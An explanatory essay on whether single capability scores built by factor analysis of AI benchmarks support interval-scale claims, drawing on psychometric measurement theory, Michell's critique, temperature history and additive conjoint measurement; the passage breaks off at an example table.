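# Interval-scale scores from factor-analysed AI benchmarks: are they scientifically justified?

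## How a table of benchmark results becomes one score

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few quantities that nobody observes directly. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence. AI researchers now apply it and some closely related methods to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is a single number for each AI model that represents its general capability or, where the benchmarks concern harmful behaviour, its safety. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to results from dozens of benchmarks.

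People use these scores to rank models, but also to compare the gaps between models and how fast the best scores rise. Both comparisons assume an interval scale, on which one point represents the same amount everywhere. The calculation does not by itself produce such a scale.

### From results to correlations

The analysis starts with a table in which each row is an AI system, each column is an item, and each entry records how that system did on that item. Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo call this a response matrix in *Data*, a chapter of Stanford University's online textbook *AI Measurement Science*. An item can be a single question. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems taken from real projects, the table has 134 systems and 500 tasks, and every entry is a pass or a fail. Other analysts treat a whole benchmark as one item, so each entry is a percentage or a rating. Zhu (2026)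 did this with a public leaderboard in *One Capability or Many?*, and obtained a table of 421 model configurations by twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Such tables usually have missing entries because nobody runs every model on every item. Only 96 of Zhu's 421 rows are complete.

The columns also come in different units. Zhu's include accuracies, a score that subtracts points for false answers, and an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. The analyst therefore standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A model with a standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average for the models in the table.

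Correlation measures how closely two columns vary together. For standardised columns, it is the average product of the two scores across all models. It is 1 if the columns are identical, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one is the negative of the other. In Zhu's complete rows, every pair of benchmarks has a positive correlation, and the average is 0.79 when calculated from ranks. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others.

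### The one-factor model

The psychologist Charles Spearman met the same pattern in 1904, in the school grades of children. His explanation, as Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, recounts it, was that grades in mathematics, English and history go together because each of them goes together with something else, which he named general intelligence. Written for benchmarks, Spearman's model is

x = λη + ε

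Here x is a model's standardised score on one benchmark. The latent variable η (eta) is a quantity that the analyst does not observe but infers from the results it is supposed to explain. A latent variable produced by factor analysis is called a *factor*. The loading λ (lambda) measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and each benchmark has its own loading. The residual ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, such as the benchmark's particular subject, a quirk of its answer format, or luck. Each AI model has one value of η, which is the same for every benchmark in the table.

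The factor model assumes that the residuals are uncorrelated with η and with one another, so any correlation between two benchmarks has to come through the factor. By convention, η has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the average of η² is one. If we multiply the equations for two benchmarks together and average over all the AI models, every term that contains a residual averages to zero, leaving λ₁λ₂. The correlation between two benchmarks is therefore the product of their loadings.

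That is enough to work backwards from correlations to loadings. Suppose that a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark correlate at 0.72, mathematics and science at 0.63, and coding and science at 0.56. Multiply the two correlations that involve mathematics and divide by the one that does not. The loadings of coding and science cancel:

λ₁² = (λ₁λ₂ × λ₁λ₃) / λ₂λ₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81 = 0.9²

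So mathematics has a loading of 0.9. Coding must then have a loading of 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and science 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. The product of these two loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, matches the remaining correlation, between coding and science. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor accounts for: 81% for mathematics, 64% for coding and 49% for science. The residuals account for the rest.

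The perfect fit here is not evidence for the model, because three correlations determine three loadings, and almost any three positive correlations would have given a solution. A fourth benchmark makes the model testable, because it adds three correlations but only one loading. If history had a loading of 0.6, it would have to correlate at 0.54 with mathematics, 0.48 with coding and 0.42 with science, and the correlations in real data could easily be different. Spearman's grades approximately passed a test of this kind. Larger batteries of intelligence tests later failed it, so the psychologist Louis Thurstone allowed several factors. Shalizi adds that Spearman was wrong even about his own data when he concluded from the good fit that a single general intelligence must exist. A good fit shows only that one common cause could have produced the correlations.

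Loadings describe the benchmarks, so the analyst still has to estimate each AI model's η, and this estimate is the factor score. Zhu uses Thurstone's regression method, which takes a weighted sum of a model's standardised results, using the weights that minimise the average squared error. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.17. Mathematics counts more than three times as much as science because its results contain much less noise. Three invented models would score as follows.

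| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.63 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The scores in the last column are in standard deviations of the factor among the models in the table, so a different collection of models would give a different unit. The scores are also estimates, and even if the analyst knew the loadings exactly, each score from three benchmarks of this quality would have a typical error of about 0.35, which is not much less than the gap between B and C.

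### Exploratory, confirmatory and other methods

In exploratory factor analysis the data determine all the loadings, and usually the number of factors too. The researcher has no prior view about which benchmark belongs with which, and names the factors afterwards by looking at what loads on them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of this type on 156 language models and ten benchmarks. It found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the total variance, with every loading above 0.76. (In the example with three benchmarks the figure is 65%, the average of the squared loadings.)

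Confirmatory factor analysis tests a hypothesis about which factors lie behind which benchmarks. The researcher fixes the hypothesis in advance, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the restricted model still reproduces the correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit a standard theory of human abilities, which separates abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, to 591 language models. No division of the tests along those lines fitted acceptably. They settled on a model with one factor behind every test and a second behind reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

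Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis and often ranks models similarly, but it has no residuals. Its first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Shalizi stresses that this is pure algebra, which summarises the table without assuming anything about how the results arose. Kearns notes that, read as a factor model, it treats all the variance as shared and none as specific to a benchmark. In the example, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the factor, because it includes some of the noise. It also weights the three benchmarks almost equally, so the two methods produce different scores from the same table.

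Item response models work at the level of the single question. An answer is right or wrong, and a straight-line equation such as x = λη + ε is a poor description of something with only two values. So the model gives the *chance* of a right answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The AI model's ability, θ (theta), corresponds to η above. Each item has a difficulty b and a slope a. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and the slope determines how quickly it rises as ability increases from there. The link function, which converts ability minus difficulty into this chance, is the S-shaped logistic curve. If all items have the same slope, the result is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Another version adds a floor for lucky guesses, around 25% for a question with four options. Kearns points out that the same curve can describe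 the expected score on a whole benchmark if we assume that its questions are equally hard.

In the linear factor model, one more unit of η adds the same amount to a benchmark score wherever the AI model starts. On a logistic curve with a slope of one, one more unit of ability θ can raise the chance of success from 50% to 73%, but further up the curve it raises it only from 88% to 95%. Steady progress in θ therefore looks like a slowdown in percentage points as the model moves up the curve.

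For all that, an item response model is a form of factor analysis. Imagine that behind each answer lies a continuous quantity,

y = aθ + d + e

and that the AI model answers correctly whenever y is above zero. This is the one-factor equation again, with the slope a as a loading that has not yet been standardised and a constant d that makes the item easy or hard. The only novelty is that the observer never sees y, just whether it crossed the line. If the noise e follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, the chance of crossing is exactly the logistic formula, with d equal to −ab. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, give the conversion into an ordinary loading, which for an ability with a standard deviation of one is a / √(a² + π²/3). A slope of 1 corresponds to a loading of 0.48, and a slope of 2 to 0.74.

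If e follows the normal distribution instead, the formula changes slightly. For that version, Takane and de Leeuw (1987) proved in *On the Relationship between Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* that the item response model is strictly equivalent to a factor analysis of variables cut into two categories, meaning that both assign the same probability to any table of right and wrong answers. *Item Response Theory*, a 2021 review by Chen, Li and colleagues, describes item response models as factor models for categorical data. So if the unit of a factor score is in doubt, the unit of θ probably is too.

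### What people claim with the scores

In *Models*, another chapter of their Stanford University textbook, Truong and Koyejo note that it is tempting to call a model with an ability of 1.8 twice as able as one with 0.9. Someone could make the same claim, and three others, about the invented scores of 1.63, 0.82 and 0.38.

The most modest claim is that A is ahead of B, which uses only the order of the scores. A stronger claim is that A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C (0.82 against 0.43, after rounding). A third is that A is twice as capable as B, because A's score of 1.63 is about twice B's 0.82. If the developers released C in January, B in July and A the following January, a fourth claim is that progress sped up, because the score rose at 0.87 points a year in the first six months and at 1.63 in the next six.

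All four claims are true of the numbers in the table, but they are meant to describe AI models. The numbers depend on choices about which models and benchmarks to include, where to put the zero, and whether to use a straight line or a curve. Which of the four claims about AI models do the numbers support?

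## What ordinal, interval and ratio scales are, and whether equal intervals may be assumed

Capability scores support only the claims that stay true when whatever is arbitrary in the numbers is changed. For length, the unit is arbitrary, so a plank that is 10 inches long is also 25.4 centimetres long. "The plank is longer than the shelf" is true in both units, but "the plank's length is a whole number" is true only in inches, so that claim depends on the choice of unit.

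### Four kinds of scale

Before Stevens (1946) published *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as the loudness of a sound, without agreeing on what measurement was. Stevens defined it broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Different rules produce different kinds of scale, which Stevens classified by how freely we can change the numbers without losing anything they represent.

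| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Exchange any label for any other, one for one | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Greater or less |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Larger or smaller differences |
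| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight | Larger or smaller ratios |

The Mohs hardness scale gives corundum a 9 and diamond a 10 because diamond scratches corundum and not the other way round. Geologists could just as well have given diamond a 50. Such a relabelling is an *order-preserving transformation*, which keeps the ranking but may change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. An *affine transformation* multiplies every score by the same positive constant and then adds a constant, so all the gaps change in the same proportion. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32.

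A claim is *meaningful* on a scale if no permitted transformation can change whether it is true. For example, the scores 1, 2 and 3.5 have gaps of 1 and 1.5, so the upper gap is larger. Taking logarithms keeps the order but changes the scores to 0, 0.69 and 1.25, with gaps of 0.69 and 0.56, so the lower gap is now larger. If the original scores were only ordinal, their logarithms are equally valid, and we cannot learn from either version which gap is really larger.

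The same happens with the invented models A, B and C, whose factor scores are 1.63, 0.82 and 0.38. After taking logarithms, A's lead over B is 0.69 and B's lead over C is 0.77, so A's lead is now the smaller one. Because the developers released the models six months apart, the speed-up in progress also becomes a slowdown. An affine transformation, such as multiplying the scores by 10 and adding 100, preserves both the speed-up and the ratio of the leads. The scores become 116.3, 108.2 and 103.8, and A's lead is still nearly twice B's. But A's score is now only 7% higher than B's, instead of about twice as high, so the scores no longer suggest that A is "twice as capable".

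So the ranking needs only an ordinal scale, the comparison of leads and the speed-up need an interval scale, and "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. "Progress was twice as fast this year" needs only an interval scale because it compares two differences, but "Capability doubles every year" depends on where zero is. Neither claim is meaningful on an ordinal scale, and neither is any claim about the shape of the curve, because some order-preserving transformation will turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line.

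Comparing means raises the same problem. Suppose one laboratory's models score 1, 4 and 16 and another's score 5, 6 and 7. The first laboratory has the higher mean, 7 against 6. If we replace each score with its square root, the second laboratory leads by 2.44 to 2.33. The medians, 4 and 6, keep their order under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Stevens therefore allowed the median on ordinal scales but required an interval scale for the mean, the standard deviation and the ordinary correlation coefficient, which are the statistics factor analysis starts from.

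Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, but he did not want to ban calculating means from ordinal scores. He wrote that the practice had a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, though the means would be wrong to the extent that the intervals were unequal.

The classification sets out what follows from having an interval scale, but it does not establish whether a particular set of scores is one. That depends on the structure of the thing the numbers represent, which also determines which transformations are permissible. According to Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, some psychometricians (specialists in psychological measurement) argued that test scores must form an interval scale because people routinely apply linear transformations to them. But people could apply the same transformations to ordinal hardness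 numbers. Similarly, rescaling a capability index so that a certain model scores 150 does not show that its points are equal in size.

### How length gets a ratio scale

The mathematician Otto Hölder described the necessary structure in 1901, and Michell (1997) restates his conditions in simpler terms in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*. The conditions concern lengths themselves, not the numbers we assign to them. Any two lengths are either equal or differ by a third length. When a length is made up of two others, their order makes no difference, and when it is made up of three or more, neither does their grouping. Between any two different lengths there is another, and the series of lengths has no gaps.

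Some of these conditions are easy to test. If a third rod exactly spans two straight rods laid end to end, it should still span them when the two are swapped. If it doesn't, length lacks the structure that Hölder described. As far as anyone can tell, the third rod always fits, but this is an empirical finding that arithmetic alone does not guarantee.

We can then measure length by counting copies of a unit rod. If seven copies fit along a plank and an eighth sticks out, the plank is between 7 and 8 units long. We can be more precise by laying ten planks of that length end to end. If 73 units fit and the 74th sticks out, each plank is between 7.3 and 7.4 units long. Hölder proved that this can go on without limit for any attribute that meets the conditions, so each length has exactly one ratio to the unit. We are free to choose only the unit, which is why length has a ratio scale. If we used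 the squares of lengths, for instance, we would have to give up addition, because rods of 3 and 4 units make a rod of 7, but 9 and 16 do not add up to 49.

Nobody knows how to add abilities the way we add lengths by laying rods end to end. Two copies of an AI model that always give the same answers solve no more problems together than one copy does. Two different models may solve more as a pair, but how many more depends on the problems and on how the models share the work. The number of problems solved is a ratio scale, since 80 problems is twice as many as 40. But a model that solves 80 does not necessarily have twice the ability of one that solves 40, because the second 40 problems may have been much harder or much easier than the first.

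This does not rule out measurement, because many physical quantities cannot be laid end to end either. Mixing a litre of water at 20 °C with another litre at 20 °C does not produce water at 40 °C. Michell stresses that the evidence that temperature and density are quantities is entirely indirect. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter, similarly argues that critics were right that the classical models of physical measurement mostly did not suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement was impossible. One indirect method is conjoint measurement, a theory of when the order of two factors' joint effects is enough to put both factors on interval scales.

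### Lord's football numbers

The best-known attack on Stevens's rules is a two-page story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), by Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service. In it, Professor X teaches that nobody may add up test scores, but secretly averages them in his locked office. He retires after a nervous breakdown, and the university lets him sell two-digit shirt numbers to its football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them, then complain that theirs are too low and that someone may have tampered with the machine.

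A statistician calculates that the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The mean of 1,600 random draws should have a standard deviation of 16 / √1600 = 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is ten of these standard deviations too low. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every set of numbers, the probability of so large a deviation is less than 1 in 100. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels. The statistician replies that the numbers "don't remember where they came from". Later the professor draws more than a billion samples from the machine, and only two have means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's.

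Lord is right about the arithmetic. The test would have been valid even if every number had first been squared, because the same inequality holds for random draws from the squares. So an analyst can use means to test whether the scores of two groups of AI models differ by more than chance, without first proving that the scores form an interval scale.

But Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) point out in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players, and that the numbers were nominal only as labels for players. The mean indicates how far somebody has biased the machine towards low numbers. If equal draws from two machines are mixed, the bias of the mixture lies halfway between theirs, much as equal volumes of warm and cold liquid mix to an intermediate temperature. Zand Scholten and Borsboom prove that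 the bias therefore has an interval scale, so the story is consistent with Stevens's rules after all. Edward Bennett had made a simpler objection in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers* (1954), which was that no one could have complained of low numbers if the shirts had carried invented symbols instead of numerals.

Lord partly softened his position in a follow-up the next year. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, he advised anyone who wants a scale-independent conclusion about a merely ordinal property to use methods that rely on order alone. All that remains of the parable is a warning against inferring the scale type from the numbers without asking what they are supposed to represent. Saying that newer AI models have higher average scores correctly describes the scores, but saying that *capability* rose twice as much this year as last makes a claim about what the scores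 are supposed to represent.

### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued, in work spanning more than a decade, that most psychometricians do this without noticing.

1. Whether an attribute is quantitative is an empirical hypothesis, and the fact that the attribute comes in an order does not establish it.
2. Psychometricians assume that abilities are quantitative.
3. They have never seriously tested the assumption, and their definition of measurement hides this.
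4. A science that accepts its central hypothesis untested and hides the fact is pathological.

Order determines only some comparisons between differences. If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A's lead over C must be larger than A's lead over B, but the order does not settle whether A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C. Michell made a similar point about ratios in 2008. If four levels of an attribute run p, q, r, s from highest to lowest, the ratio of p to s must be larger than the ratio of q to r, but the ratio of p to q could be larger or smaller than the ratio of r to s. He calculates that order leaves exactly half of all such comparisons undetermined, and so describes order as half of quantity.

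Abilities might not even have a complete order. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, notes that if one person correctly answers every question that another does, and some that the other misses, the first has clearly done better. If each answers some questions that the other misses, their answers alone do not rank them. We can still rank them by counting correct answers, but the counting then supplies an order that the answers did not contain. The same applies when two AI models each solve benchmark questions that the other misses.

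One can avoid the question of whether intervals are equal by defining ability as the test score. Stevens favoured this approach, *operationism*, on which the meaning of a concept is the set of operations used to specify it. Michell objects that this settles by stipulation something that should be investigated. Also, if "capability" just means the score on an index, nobody can be wrong about the size of the gaps, but there is no reason to expect two equal gaps to have anything else in common.

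Few dispute that psychometricians assume the attributes they measure are quantitative. Michell quotes the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1918 credo, "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount", and the standard textbook of the 1960s, in which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick wrote that mental test theory most often specifies interval measurement. The one-factor model also depends on this assumption, because it multiplies a loading by a factor score and adds a residual, and these operations make no sense for an attribute that has only an order.

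Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede much of Michell's charge. They think it applies to classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over an infinite number of imaginary repetitions of the test. Such an average exists for any test, so no data can contradict the theory. They also concede that an item response model with a continuous ability assumes that the ability is quantitative. But they deny that psychometricians accept this assumption without testing it.

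### Do item response models test the assumption?

Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that item response models make predictions, and that researchers regularly reject these models when the data do not fit. Each model assumes that ability is quantitative, that it alone affects the answers, and that the chance of a correct answer follows a certain curve. When the predictions fail, any of these assumptions could be wrong. The same problem arises throughout science, since according to the Quine–Duhem thesis no hypothesis can be tested in isolation. They therefore argue that if testing assumptions jointly is a pathology, all science is probably pathological.

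They add that Michell's preferred tests, which come from conjoint measurement, have the same limitation. Suppose a question is worded so that able people tend to read too much into it and choose a complicated wrong answer. It could be harder than another question for them and easier for everyone else. Ability and difficulty would then not combine by simple addition, and the data would fail Michell's test even if ability were a quantity. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the problem lies with the question or the attribute.

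The defence works against the claim that psychometricians test nothing. It is less successful as a defence of equal intervals, because a model might also fit if ability were merely ordinal. Michell doubts that the usual tests of fit would reveal the difference. Test developers typically start with a large pool of questions and discard those that fit badly, and with enough effort they can assemble a set that fits almost any model. A more basic difficulty is that if we stretch part of the ability scale and bend the curve to match, the model makes the same predictions. Good fit therefore supports the scale and the curve only as a pair, and the case for equal intervals is only as strong as the reason for choosing that curve.

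Michell argues that the intervals come from the errors in people's responses. In the Guttman model, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, a test is free of all disturbance, so everybody solves every question below their level of ability and fails every question above it. Such data give only the order of people and questions, because someone slightly above a question's difficulty and someone far above it both get it right every time. On the logistic curve, the first might succeed 55% of the time and the second 95%, and the model converts these percentages into distances. Removing all disturbance from a test would therefore remove the intervals, which Michell compares to planets around a star that are visible through a haze but disappear when it clears.

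The comparison is not quite fair, because randomness does not always interfere with something that would otherwise be exact. A 55% chance of solving a problem may be as real a property of a person as a fixed limit would be. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also point out that using probability does not commit anyone to quantity, because some probabilistic models only sort people into classes. But Michell is right that the unit comes from how quickly success turns into failure as questions get harder. That rate may depend as much on the questions as on the person. A language model that always gives the same answer to a question has either a 0% or a 100% chance of success on it, so the percentages for such a model reflect the mix of questions in the benchmark.

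Michell would want a theory of the ability itself that explains what makes one problem require exactly twice the ability of another. Theories of cognitive development sometimes explain why one problem is harder than another, but he knows of none that explains how much harder. Until one does, he regards tests on the pattern of errors as second best.

### Is it a pathology?

Michell calls a science pathological only when its practitioners leave a hypothesis untested and also ignore or disguise the omission. His evidence from psychology is the spread of Stevens's definition of measurement as any assignment of numerals by a rule. Under that definition, anyone with a rule is already measuring, so the question of whether the attribute is quantitative never comes up. In the psychology library of a large European university, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used some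 version of Stevens's definition, and none gave anything like the usual definition in physics, where measuring is finding the ratio of a magnitude to a unit.

This is decent evidence about textbooks, though not about motives. Borsboom, one of Michell's critics, also supports it. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), he complains that operationist thinking is common throughout psychology and that classical test theory still dominates the field. The 2004 defence may therefore apply better to the specialists who build item response models than to the psychologists who use test scores.

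Michell would drop his charge of pathology if psychometricians said openly that they were assuming, for now, that the attributes they measure are quantitative, and that the assumption ought to be investigated. Researchers who score AI models could do the same. Few currently discuss the matter, if Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, is right that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory. But openly assuming equal intervals would not better support the comparisons of gaps between scores that rest on that assumption.

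### Adopting a scale because it is useful

Lord and Novick offered a different justification in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). They accepted that the procedure behind a test score may yield only a ranking, but held that an analyst can still stipulate that the scores form an interval scale. In their view, the stipulation is justified if the resulting scores predict something of interest, such as success in a course.

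There is evidence that the choice of numbers often matters little for this purpose. Labovitz assigned numbers to ranks in many different ways, 18 of them generated at random by a computer. He then correlated each set with whichever set he had chosen to treat as the true scores, and the correlations were so high that he judged the error negligible.

A high correlation between two sets of scores, however, does little to support claims about the gaps between scores. The numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares, but the steps between the original numbers are all equal, while the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. If these were the scores of ten AI models released a month apart, the original numbers would show steady progress, and the squares would show the monthly gain growing more than sixfold. Both sets of scores would predict a third variable about equally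 well.

Michell replies to Lord and Novick that usefulness is no reason to believe an empirical claim. A score can predict success in a course because the two have been correlated in the past, and insurers make such predictions without supposing that they have measured anything. This seems right as far as it goes. If prediction is the only purpose, we may choose whichever scale predicts best, but the best scale may depend on what we are predicting, and predicting well doesn't show which gaps are really equal.

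A more modest version of the pragmatic view survives the objection. Michell quotes the psychologist Susan Embretson, who accepts that abilities have "no natural metric" but observes that, when data fit the Rasch model, equal intervals have a uniform meaning for the logarithm of the odds of solving an item. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, on every item and at every level. The claim that A's lead is larger than B's in this sense is definite and can be tested against data. But it is a claim about odds on a certain kind of test, and extending it to capability in general requires a further argument.

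### Whether the right experiments are possible

Michell believes that psychologists could test for quantity if they tried, but Günter Trendler doubts it. In *Measurement Theory, Psychology and the Revolution That Cannot Happen* (2009), he argues that measurement in physics depended on experimental control. Physicists built apparatus in which an effect depended on a few conditions, varied those conditions one at a time, and shut out everything else. Only then did they find regularities exact enough to reveal quantities. Trendler thinks psychological phenomena cannot be controlled in this way. For example, an experimenter cannot raise someone's motivation by a set amount while holding their attention and their memory of similar puzzles fixed. On this view, conjoint measurement helps little because it requires the control that psychologists lack.

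This generalises from past failures and is not a proof, but it explains why the mathematics has changed so little in practice. It carries less weight for AI models, because a researcher can do things with a model that are impossible with a person: copy it exactly, erase its memory of the previous question, ask it the same question a thousand times, and train a series of models that differ only in the amount of computation. But the researcher sets the amount of computation, not the ability, and one purpose of a capability scale is to show how much ability a given amount of computation produces.

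### How temperature got its scale

Temperature is the most encouraging precedent, because it too began as little more than an order of warmer and colder. Stevens wrote that we mark off equal intervals of temperature by noting equal volumes of expansion. But the intervals depend on which liquid is used, a problem that Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, are each marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with a hundred equal divisions in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. At most one of them can be marking off equal intervals of temperature, and checking which one seems to require already knowing the true temperature.

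In the eighteenth century, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc looked for an independent way to check whether a thermometer's degrees were equal. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50 degrees. Mercury thermometers came closest to that reading. But his reasoning assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which others had reason to doubt.

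In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to make fewer assumptions, requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities. These results ruled out mercury as the standard, but they did not prove that air expands evenly.

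William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without referring to any particular substance. He based his definition on the work an ideal engine could extract from heat. Nobody could build such an engine, so he and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour and used the results to correct the gas thermometer. They made those measurements with ordinary thermometers, the same instruments they were correcting. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to develop a better theory, and use the theory to improve the standard.

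The history of temperature measurement suggests an answer to both sides of the dispute over psychometrics. Physicists kept finding situations in which rival scales led to different predictions, about mixtures, gases and engines, and they changed the scale or the theory when the predictions failed. They began measuring temperature before they had proved that it was a quantity, whereas Michell recommends proving this first. They also continued this work when the mercury thermometer was already useful, so they did not treat usefulness as enough.

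Mercury and alcohol thermometers rank temperatures in the same order but place the halfway point differently. Two capability indexes built from different benchmarks could likewise rank every AI model identically but differ on the size of every gap between models. To choose between the indexes, researchers would need a test like De Luc's mixtures. They would have to predict the effect of a gap of a given size and find that the effect is the same wherever on the scale the gap lies.

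## The conditions under which order alone yields equal intervals

De Luc checked the degrees of a thermometer by their effects on mixtures. Additive conjoint measurement does something similar for two factors that act together, such as the ability of an AI model and the difficulty of a benchmark. It uses only the order of the success rates, which under certain conditions is enough to put both factors on interval scales. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version of the theory in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a more general one in 1964.

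### Making up for ability with difficulty

Suppose that models P, Q and R take a hard, a medium and an easy benchmark, with these success rates.

| Model | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Q | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| R | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Whether Q's lead over P is larger than R's lead over Q depends on the benchmark. On the hard benchmark, Q leads P by 15 percentage points and R leads Q by 23, but on the easy one Q leads P by 23 and R leads Q by 15.

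We can compare the leads better by matching scores across benchmarks. Q does as well on the hard benchmark as P does on the medium one (27%), so Q's lead over P exactly offsets the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. R does as well on the hard benchmark as Q does on the medium one (50%), so R's lead over Q offsets the same difference. The two leads must therefore be equal. Comparing the medium benchmark with the easy one gives the same result, because Q on medium matches P on easy (50%) and R on medium matches Q on easy (73%).

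The difference between two benchmarks serves as the unit here, as a rod does in measuring length. We can continue the series by looking for a model that does as well on the hard benchmark as R does on the medium one, and so on. The models in such a series, called a *standard sequence*, are equally spaced in ability. We use the percentages only to decide which of two results is better, or whether they are equal, so squaring them all would not change the sequence.

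The method would have failed if R had scored 65% on the medium benchmark, because no scale of ability could then have fit all the scores. The hard and medium benchmarks would still have implied that the two leads were equal. But R's score on medium would have been lower than Q's on easy, so the medium and easy benchmarks would have implied that R's lead over Q was the smaller one.

### The conditions and the theorem

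Write (a, x) ≽ (b, y) if model a's success rate on benchmark x is at least as high as model b's on benchmark y, and (a, x) ~ (b, y) if the two rates are equal. The aim is to find a number f for each model's ability and a number g for each benchmark's ease such that

(a, x) ≽ (b, y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y)

This already assumes that we can compare results on different benchmarks. Two success rates are comparable, but a percentage and an Elo rating are not.

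The simplest condition is *independence*, also known as single cancellation:

if (a, x) ≽ (b, x), then (a, w) ≽ (b, w) for every benchmark w

If one model is better than another on one benchmark, it must be at least as good on all of them. Likewise, if one benchmark is easier than another for one model, it can't be harder for any other model. Any additive scale satisfies both conditions, because the term common to both sides of each comparison cancels.

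Independence produces a ranking of the models and a ranking of the benchmarks, but no distances. It implies that a better model on an easier benchmark beats a worse model on a harder one. It does not settle whether the worse model on the easier benchmark beats the better model on the harder one. A 3 × 3 table has 18 pairs of results that differ in both model and benchmark, and independence leaves nine of them open. As Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke explain in *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods* (2016), these are the comparisons that *double cancellation* constrains:

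if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x)

Suppose that moving from x to y makes up for using model a instead of b, and that moving from y to z makes up for using b instead of c. Then moving from x to z must make up for using a instead of c.

*Solvability* requires that there are no gaps in either factor. For any models a and b and any benchmark x, there is a benchmark w on which b does exactly as well as a does on x:

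(b, w) ~ (a, x)

Similarly, for any result and any benchmark, some model achieves that result on that benchmark. This is very demanding, because even the weakest model could then match the best result on some benchmark. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), the standard treatise by David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, requires an exact match only where one available benchmark is too hard and another is too easy.

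The *Archimedean condition* is that no difference in ability is infinitely large compared with another. Let y be easier than x, and let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be a standard sequence of models, so that

(mᵢ₊₁, x) ~ (mᵢ, y) for every i

If the sequence is infinite, it must eventually pass any given model. The corresponding condition for length is that enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will always be longer than a long one.

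Luce and Tukey proved that numbers f and g exist whenever these conditions hold. They also proved that any other numbers f′ and g′ whose sums give the same order must have the form

f′ = αf + β and g′ = αg + γ

where α is positive. Ability and ease are therefore both on interval scales. They share a unit, because α is the same for both, but we can choose their zeros separately.

### A table with no additive scale

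The next table looks harmless.

| Model | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| b | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| c | 60% | 75% | 90% |

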